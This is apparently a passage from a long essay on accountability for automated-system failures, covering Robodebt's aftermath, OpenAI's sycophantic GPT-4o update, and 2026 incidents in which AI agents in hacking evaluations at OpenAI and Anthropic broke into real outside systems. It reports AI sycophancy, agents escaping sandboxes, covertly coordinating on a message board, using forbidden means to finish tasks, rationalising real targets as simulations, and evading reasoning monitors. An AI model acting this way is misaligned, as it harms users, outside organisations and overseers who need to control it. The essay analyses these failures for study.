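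The Greens, an Australian political party, complained that the scheme's political and bureaucratic "architects" had "walked away scot-free", according to The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026). The National Anti-Corruption Commission agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms but distinguished corruption from serious maladministration. This leaves a gap for negligent conduct that affects hundreds of thousands of people but involves no provable dishonesty. Disciplinary findings can cover officials in that gap, but not ministers.

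### What the victims received

The government cancelled the debts it had based on averaging and refunded what it had collected. It also paid about $112 million under the 2021 settlement. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement worth up to $548.5 million, of which $475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs.

Most people the government wrongly took money from can choose a fixed payment of $1,750. Those who paid nothing, or who owed at least as much as they had paid, can receive $1,000 if they show the debt caused them a loss. Anyone in these groups can instead apply for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for psychiatric injury. SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered, which would make the average payment $3,800 before deductions. The court expects the individual assessments to take until July 2028.

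The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. The Royal Commission had heard from mothers whose children died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

### Keeping legal warnings in view

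Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations address the points where warnings were lost. The Commission recommended that departments attach any legal advice about the need for new legislation to the proposal that goes to cabinet. It also recommended that they finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not, and that they tell senior officials about important tribunal decisions.

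The first of these would probably have made the most difference, because ministers would have seen the 2014 advice beside the claim that no legislation was needed. In February 2026 the government told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that this rule and most of the recommendations about government lawyers were in force. The three-month rule is more modest, since a department can still decide not to finish a draft. But someone now has to write down the reason, which makes it harder to say later that the question never came up.

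## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a bad update to its chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI is a *frontier lab*, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of the staff who tried the new version before its release thought it seemed slightly off, but the company's measurements looked good, so it went ahead. The staff's impression was the clearest warning OpenAI had, and it was less definite than the written legal advice that the officials behind Robodebt had.

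The update made GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning more likely to flatter users or agree with them even when this is against their interest. Some replies were merely silly, as when a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT said the idea had potential. Others were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

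About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April. Most of what outsiders know about the release comes from a longer account that OpenAI published three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It is unusually candid but still the company's own version of events.

### How approval teaches a model to flatter

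After a chatbot has learned from large amounts of text and examples of good answers, companies usually train it further with *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, which may measure accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer.

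People tend to like answers that agree with them. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2022 that training on human feedback made models more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. The following year they found that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a truthful one, so training on those ratings can produce a flattering chatbot without anyone intending it.

Changes that are harmless separately can have this effect together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model writes one honest answer and one flattering answer. Each answer's total score is a weighted average of quality and user approval.

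| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| User approval | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Total with 20% of the weight on approval | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Total with 40% of the weight on approval | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Suppose also that approval starts with no weight, and that two teams each propose a change that shifts 20% of the weight to it. Each team tests its change alone and finds that the honest answer still scores higher. With both changes, the flattering answer scores slightly higher, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

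### What went into the update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, staff tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into a single model and evaluated that model. The April update included changes that had each looked beneficial on their own and were meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of a user and more recent data.

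One of the changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside ChatGPT's answers. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But in its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

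User approval had already shaped GPT-4o in other ways. According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on the users' preferences. Removing the thumbs signal could therefore undo the latest change but leave the underlying tendency in place.

### The tests and the decision to release

OpenAI then put the combined model through its *release review*, in which a company decides whether to release a model or update to staff or the public. The review included *evaluations*, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The results for mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness mostly looked good.

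The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. It had some evaluations for deception and for *hallucination*, where a model makes up facts, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. No evaluation in the review measured sycophancy.

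OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an *A/B test*, a live trial that compares two versions of a product. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users seemed to like the new version.

The remaining check was an informal "vibe check", in which experienced staff talked to the model at length to see whether it behaved as OpenAI wanted. Some were concerned about its tone and style, and some said it felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, none explicitly raised sycophancy during this testing.

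The company had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good results. It chose to launch, and a week later said this was "the wrong call". Neither of its accounts names the person who made the decision.

Most of these steps were reasonable on their own. The lack of a sycophancy evaluation is the hardest to defend, because the risk was well known. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behavior, already discouraged sycophancy, and the company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. By Thompson's standard of negligent ignorance, the people responsible for OpenAI's release review should have had one too.

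### Numbers against impressions

The trial that OpenAI trusted over its testers measured much the same thing that training had rewarded. OpenAI had trained the model on thumbs ratings and then counted thumbs ratings to judge the result, so a model that had learned to flatter people would do well because it flattered them. Trusting the trial still sounds prudent, since it recorded what real users preferred and the testers could not say precisely what was wrong. But the testers were the only people in the review asking whether the model's manner was good for users as well as pleasing to them.

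Another calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose 10% of candidate updates are seriously sycophantic. These do well in a live trial 90% of the time, while sound updates do well 60% of the time. A good trial result then raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10% to about 14%. Now suppose testers feel uneasy about half of the sycophantic updates but only a tenth of the sound ones. If they are uneasy about an update that did well in the trial, the chance that it is sycophantic is

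(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 45%.

The testers would still be wrong slightly more often than right. Even so, their unease would be a strong reason to wait and investigate, especially since a short delay to a routine update does little harm. The good trial result would provide no reassurance. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position to the Thiokol engineers who could not quantify their concern about cold O-rings, and in both cases the people with quantitative evidence prevailed.

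### The withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained, and by Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

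This was a quick correction, and it limited how long people used the worst version. However, the earlier version had a similar fault.

### What reporters learned later

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. Its account of the release broadly matches OpenAI's but makes the warning look more specific.

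The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check. A team member said the team had found that the new version, known internally as HH, felt off. It prolonged conversations too readily and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be literally true if the discussion took place outside the formal test, and OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. But if the employees are right, the company had a named problem that someone could have investigated before the launch, rather than just a vague feeling.

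According to the investigation, four employees said that users in the trial were more likely to return to HH each day. By April 2025, how often people came back had become an important measure for the team running ChatGPT. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company watches this figure because it shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to." Return visits can reflect usefulness, but people may also come back because a chatbot flatters them.

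OpenAI had some evidence that heavy use could be a bad sign. In autumn 2024 its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more. Either way, whether people return each day is a poor measure of whether they are better off.

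In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress, so the company could not tell how common such conversations were.

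OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March. GG was one of the "last couple of" updates that Altman had publicly called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept it because an older version would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI told users that the restored version gave "more balanced responses", which was true only in comparison with HH.

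Reverting to the previous version was a natural choice in an emergency. But it probably mattered more than the original release, because HH was available to everyone for only a few days, while GPT-4o remained the default until August.

### Harm to users and the lawsuits

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some of the crises happened outside the days when HH was in use, and case reports cannot show how many would have happened anyway.

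After August 2025, OpenAI's safety staff analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. This larger figure shows that many vulnerable people use ChatGPT but, again, not that ChatGPT made them ill.

The best-known lawsuit concerns a death two weeks before the April update. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025). His parents' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that GPT-4o drew him away from his family to increase engagement. Their lawyer told TIME that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for a week instead of months before its original launch in May 2024, to beat Google.

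OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In its court filing, the company blames his "misuse" of the product and notes that its terms prohibit asking for advice about suicide, TechSpot reports. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was blaming a teenager for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

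Later complaints describe OpenAI as an amoral calculator, much as early critics described NASA. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed for Allan Brooks, alleges that OpenAI and Altman deliberately made ChatGPT addictive and sycophantic, knowing that some users would suffer depression and psychosis. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team to rush out the original GPT-4o. It quotes an employee as saying staff "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch."

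State governments have also sued OpenAI, first Florida in June 2026 and then eight more states in October. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarises the eight states' claim that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. According to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026), OpenAI responded that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

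OpenAI has admitted part of what its critics say, including that the April update was sycophantic and that releasing it was a mistake. It has also acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. In October 2025, Altman said that GPT-4o "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want."

The evidence about the April release fits a mistake better than a deliberate decision to harm people. OpenAI misread what users' approval meant, then withdrew the update within days, at some embarrassment. The company's later decisions about GPT-4o are harder to excuse as ignorance, because by then it knew the model could be harmful.

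### What became of GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested that the replacement felt colder, and the company quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Some users were deeply attached to the older model. One man told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models had improved and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that another reason was OpenAI's difficulty containing the model's potential for harm. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers kept limited access until 3 April, and developers could still build GPT-4o into their own products.

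### Changes to the release process

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds to block a launch. It would do this based on testers' impressions or indirect measurements, even when a live trial looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the release review, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

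The new rule on blocking launches is the most valuable of these because it addresses the decision that went wrong. Under the old process, testers had no agreed way to stop a release, even when they were right. But OpenAI did not say how serious testers' doubts would have to be to block a launch, or who could insist on a delay if the people running the product disagreed.

The company's earlier promise to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction is less convincing. Doing so would help with flattery that people soon tire of, as many did with HH, but would do little for someone who grows attached to a chatbot that is harming them, since they may report being satisfied for months.

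Days after the withdrawal, Fortune (2025) quoted experts who thought that the whole industry had the problem and that there was no easy fix. In August, however, Fortune (2025) reported that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5 showed significant progress on sycophancy compared with GPT-4o. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

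Those tests show that OpenAI trained a better model, but they are little evidence of whether the release review would now stop a bad one. Better evidence would be an update that OpenAI held back because testers were uneasy, even though it did well in its trial. Outsiders would rarely hear of such a case.

A later, mostly harmless episode suggests that unexpected effects of training still reached users. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI had rewarded answers that happened to mention goblins and other creatures, and these mentions spread beyond that personality. The company traced the pattern back to GPT-5.1, but it became noticeable only during tests of GPT-5.5.

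In October 2025, six months after the withdrawal, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told all employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. Four employees described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

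## Two security-testing failures at frontier labs in 2026

OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update because its tests had measured the wrong things. In 2026, tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, did damage directly. While the companies were measuring how well their models could attack computer systems, some of the models broke into the real systems of outside organisations.

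Labs run such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before its release. Both companies had turned off the filters that normally block hacking, because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to attack. This was reasonable as long as nothing could leave the test environment and someone was monitoring it.

The models worked as *agents*, meaning they pursued a task over many steps, using software tools and choosing each step themselves.

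### What OpenAI's staff saw

Most of the agents that OpenAI was training and testing in spring 2026 were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one of the company's teams saw an agent using an improvised message board inside OpenAI's network and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has not said which team this was or whom it told.

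According to a longer technical report from OpenAI, a second warning came on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test in which agents have to find and exploit weaknesses in software. They learned that the agents were using the message board and moving through OpenAI's network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal service that supplied software to the tests, and the service failed. Staff investigating the outage the next day found an unauthorised user with administrator control of the service. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' login details, closed the weaknesses they had found and built a new copy. Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident did not know that the board existed or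 understand why the agents' communication mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July.

By the end of the next day, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the following day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

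On 19 July OpenAI's security tool raised another alert, this time about unusual activity inside the company's network. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, after the agents had gained further access to OpenAI's systems. The next day staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and it replied that it already had. OpenAI realised at this point that it was the source of the breach, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. It had been unaware of its role for about a week, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

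### Why OpenAI did not stop the tests sooner

The warnings reached different people. The team in May had seen agents communicating and going online, while the leaders who handled the July outage saw a compromised software service. The leaders knew of several weaknesses in that service and had fixed them, so restarting the tests was reasonable from their position. But the repairs did not change the agents, which still tended to look for ways around their restrictions. NASA's booster engineers made a similar mistake when they found a local cause for damage to an O-ring, fixed it and went on flying.

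This was structural secrecy, and the problem's unfamiliarity made it worse. Security staff tend to ask how an intruder got in and how to shut it out. They are less likely to ask why agents in separate tests are exchanging messages, which is a question for the researchers who train the agents. OpenAI concluded that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

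The decision of 27 June is harder to explain in this way, because the on-call staff knew about the message board and which test was involved. They may have thought the alert was a false alarm, since a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity. But even if the message board seemed harmless, it was a reason to stop the test. The agents were meant to attempt the tasks separately, and their scores would mean little if they had been helping one another.

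OpenAI has not published those employees' reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the on-call staff misjudged the danger, followed a rule, or doubted their authority to halt a test. Mowshowitz (2026) criticises this omission in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs, and it has promised clearer rules on who can stop or restart a test.

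OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," but in the summary it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have." The second wording is right by Thompson's standard of negligent ignorance, because nobody needed to foresee an attack on Hugging Face to know that agents going online without permission called for a pause.

The delay also affected the model that did most of the damage, an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI trained it while agents had the first message board and unintended internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that training sometimes rewarded agents for completing tasks by forbidden means, which can make them more likely to do so again. This tendency was a latent condition that remained after the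 repairs in early July, because staff had rebuilt the software service but had not changed the model.

Models like these write out their reasoning as they work, and OpenAI already used automated monitors to check that reasoning for signs of misconduct. The company ran the monitors on many training runs and most of the coding agents its staff used, but not on these tests. OpenAI says that if it had, the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

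That estimate is for the system OpenAI had in late August, after its investigators had studied the incident and become better at spotting this kind of behaviour. The monitors available in early July might have done worse. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the June alert had not led anyone to stop the test.

OpenAI turned off its filters because they change what a model can do, which would have made the test less realistic. That does not explain the missing monitors, since a monitor can alert staff without affecting the model's score. OpenAI says it had focused its monitoring more on coding agents than on research. The gap therefore seems to have resulted from general priorities, and possibly nobody decided to leave these particular tests unmonitored.

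Several choices about the test made trouble more likely. ExploitGym's creators suspected that some of its tasks were impossible, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its public products can, and agents that reasoned longer were more likely to use the board. Hard tasks and generous limits are sensible ways to find out the most a model can do, but they also give an agent that cannot succeed honestly plenty of time to try something else.

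The agents' instructions mattered too. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software set-up of its public products. In these preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the instructions it used in the original tests. Without them, outsiders cannot judge how clearly the company had told the agents what was off limits.

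### Anthropic and its testing partner

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents affecting three outside organisations. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the search and notified the organisations four days later. The two it could reach had not noticed anything.

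All three incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of new models for several frontier labs. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the test machines were online, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company had checked, so neither knew about the mistake until Anthropic's review.

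Each side could easily have missed it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Most of Anthropic's tests ran without it. An engineer at Irregular could have seen a connected machine without suspecting a mistake, while an engineer at Anthropic could have written the usual instructions and assumed they were true. Irregular now plans to agree each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers in writing, which suggests the two companies had not done this reliably before.

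Irregular also typically has only 48 to 72 hours to put several models through thousands of simulated attacks. In one test, its engineers gave the fictional target company a name that matched a real website. They normally check for such matches but missed this one, which Irregular attributes to human error. The short deadlines plausibly created production pressure, although Irregular has not blamed them for either mistake.

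The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes several security experts who found the company's explanation inadequate. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that Irregular gives three different reasons for the matching name: its staff overlooked the website, the website was too obscure to find, and new websites can appear after engineers have designed a test. Checking names again before each test would directly address only the last reason. Woodward also objected that Irregular gave no dates and named nobody responsible for the improvements. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario.

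Anthropic named no individuals either. It says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, and that it follows a "blameless postmortem culture", in which a company looks for the causes of a failure without blaming individuals. This can encourage employees to be open about their mistakes. But Thompson's objection to the 11 September commission applies here too, because outsiders cannot tell whether somebody neglected a duty to check the connection or nobody had that duty.

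A shared supplier can spread one mistake across competing labs. Irregular says that models from a few of its customers targeted the same real website. Meta and OpenAI have each acknowledged that one of their models broke into a real system during an Irregular test, and Google has confirmed that its models entered real companies' systems during testing, The Indian Express reported in September 2026.

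### One layer of protection

A month after its first report, Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its instructions to Claude did not provide a second layer, since they described the environment without forbidding anything or limiting where Claude could search. Because the description was wrong, it gave Claude a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic now advises testers to tell a model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access.

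This happened while Anthropic was working to strengthen its defences across the company. It had begun that effort in April, and it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic says the effort "missed" evaluations, especially those run by other companies. The tests used separate machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data, so they probably looked safe to anyone considering only the risk to Anthropic, but they put other organisations in danger.

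Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran. For most tests, however, it had software review only a sample of the transcripts afterwards, and a sample can easily miss events this rare. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Suppose a lab reviews a random 1% of its transcripts and recognises every incident it sees. Its chance of finding at least one of the six is

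1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%.

Reviewing 10% of the transcripts would raise the chance to 47%, and a 90% chance would require reviewing almost a third. Anthropic has not said how large its samples were. In practice, a reviewer would also overlook some incidents. Irregular notes that transcripts of hacking tests contain many attacks that the test called for, and that the harmful actions often came after hundreds of steps.

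To work quickly in its July review, Anthropic used an AI agent to search the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. This was a weakness, because a mistaken belief about internet access had caused the incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation investigating the incidents, staff found a set of transcripts from machines that were also online, which the search had missed. Anthropic reported this in September.

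These transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work, most of it unrelated to hacking tests. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

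### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." A *harness* is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks, and *alignment* is how far a model behaves as people intend. According to this first diagnosis, Claude had attacked real systems mostly because it believed they were part of the exercise. The main evidence for this belief was Claude's written reasoning.

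By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It found that the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had behaved recklessly by pursuing their task even when doing so could cause harm. It added that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

Some of the new evidence came from *resampling*. Investigators restarted a model from a chosen point in the record of an incident, sometimes after changing the information it saw, and observed whether it acted differently. If the model attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, clearer signs that the systems were real should make it stop.

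| Model | What Anthropic reported in July | What it found by September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised that its target was real and continued | Assumed the real company was part of the exercise; attacked less often when given clues that nobody had authorised it |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Suspected it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation | Behaved much the same when the signs of reality were clearer; stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
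| Internal research model | Stopped once it realised that its target was real | Continued in most reruns, so stopping may have been luck |

The results for Mythos 5 are the most worrying. Other copies of the model, shown the same information without the task history, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This suggests that commitment to the task had distorted the original copy's reading of the evidence. The model was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when investigators told it that no outsider would see its answers.

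The finding about the internal research model undermines one of the more hopeful points in the July report. Anthropic had expressed "cautious optimism", partly because its newest model had stopped of its own accord. It had also warned against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents, and the reruns support that warning, since a model that stops once may still carry on in most runs.

Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed behaviour this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how meaningful the lower figure is. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that they were in a simulation, which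 this time was true.

Monitoring may not fully solve the problem either. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. A separate system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

The July and September diagnoses are compatible. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been offline, and a more cautious model would have stopped despite the open connection. But the July diagnosis alone would have led to a narrower remedy, because disconnecting the test machines would not make a model less reckless in ordinary work, where it often needs internet access. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely, however, when nobody has asked Claude to carry out an attack.

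The first diagnosis was also convenient for Anthropic, since a faulty test set-up damages an AI company less than a reckless product does. Anthropic says its early analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That is believable, and its public correction counts in its favour.

### When an AI agent takes the harmful step

Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic wrote a rule telling a model to break into an outside organisation, whereas in Michigan and Australia people had chosen the rule that caused the harm, even if they misunderstood its effects. OpenAI says the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed."

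The claim that nobody chose the harm is therefore more accurate about the people involved than it was in those cases. It is less accurate about the events as a whole, because some AI agents made something close to a choice when they considered whether an attack was allowed and then went ahead. One of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then weighed this against its goal of finding a solution.

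About 1,200 agents used the message board, each in its own test environment, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an investigation by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Forlini reports that around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, so a single agent often did only part of it.

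Some of the agents' exchanges resemble those in human organisations. One agent paused because it thought its instructions did not cover harming real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation, although no person had given any. Other agents refused to join in, and one called the activity "clearly unethical." Their refusals did not alert OpenAI's staff, who learned of the attack only after Hugging Face announced it.

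An explanation of what happened can reasonably count the agents among the many hands, but holding them responsible is harder to justify. Thompson wrote his conditions for people, and philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can know or intend anything in the relevant sense. Anthropic's change of diagnosis shows how hard it is even to establish what a model took to be true. An AI agent also cannot compensate anyone. OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its files, which may prevent that model from doing further harm, but the people who ran the tests still have to answer for the breach.

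AI agents could become a new kind of moral crumple zone, in which people blame the technology instead of a human operator. A story about a runaway AI could then protect the managers who left a test unwatched, and such a story can easily take hold. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction explaining that a misunderstanding had left the test environment online and that, according to Anthropic, the models had not escaped.

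The agents' part in the harm does not reduce the responsibility of the people who ran the tests. Under Thompson's standard, those people needed to foresee only the general kind of failure, that a capable model might use forbidden means to complete a hard task. Both labs knew this could happen. OpenAI had published research a decade earlier on *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Anthropic had reported milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in its own models.

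OpenAI's failure is harder to excuse in one respect, because its staff had twice seen agents break out of their restrictions before the July outage. But its test environment was more secure than Anthropic's, and the agents got past it by using previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic had no comparable warning, but it could have found the open connection by trying to reach the internet from a test machine before the tests began.

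Such agents also change how layered defences fail. The holes in Reason's model line up by chance, but an agent that cannot finish its task may search for them. If it can communicate with other agents, as OpenAI's did, they can all use what it finds. A low failure rate is also less reassuring when a lab repeats a test thousands of times. At the rate Anthropic found in July, a lab would have about a 35% chance of at least one incident in 10,000 runs. The true risk would depend heavily on the test's design, since four of the six harmful runs came from the same exercise.

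## What the cases share and where they differ

In each of the six cases, people approved one part of a system and relied on someone or something else to catch its mistakes. The two labs' security tests have separate rows here:

| Case | Decisive choices, and who made them | What people knew | Protection they relied on | Who first saw the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Uber staff delayed emergency braking, switched off Volvo's system and removed the second employee | Some knew the braking limits; others knew that operators used phones | One operator watching the road | Federal investigators, after the death |
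| Michigan | The agency ordered automatic fraud decisions; a consultant recommended averaging wages | Managers could see the agency losing most fraud appeals | Legal review and claimants' right to appeal | Agency staff noticed too many fraud findings in 2015; a state review and lawsuits exposed the rest |
| Sepsis model | Epic trained it on billing codes; hospital managers adopted it | Epic knew its definition of sepsis; hospitals had their patients' outcomes | Epic's accuracy figures and other hospitals' checks | Researchers at one health system, three years after release |
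| Robodebt | Human Services automated income averaging; ministers approved the plan | Government lawyers had doubted that it was lawful since 2014 | Recipients correcting errors and, later, the Ombudsman's report | Some officials, before it began |
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI's teams gave users' approval more weight; someone at the company approved the release | Testers felt that something was off; the trial results were good | A live trial with users | Users, within days |
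| OpenAI's tests | Staff ran hacking tests without monitors and let them continue after an alert | One team saw agents online in May; on-call staff knew about the message board in June | A closed test network | OpenAI's staff, about a week after the breach |
| Anthropic's tests | Irregular's test machines were online; Anthropic told Claude they were not | Neither company knew about the mismatch | The other company's part of the set-up | Anthropic's staff, searching old records |

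### What recurs

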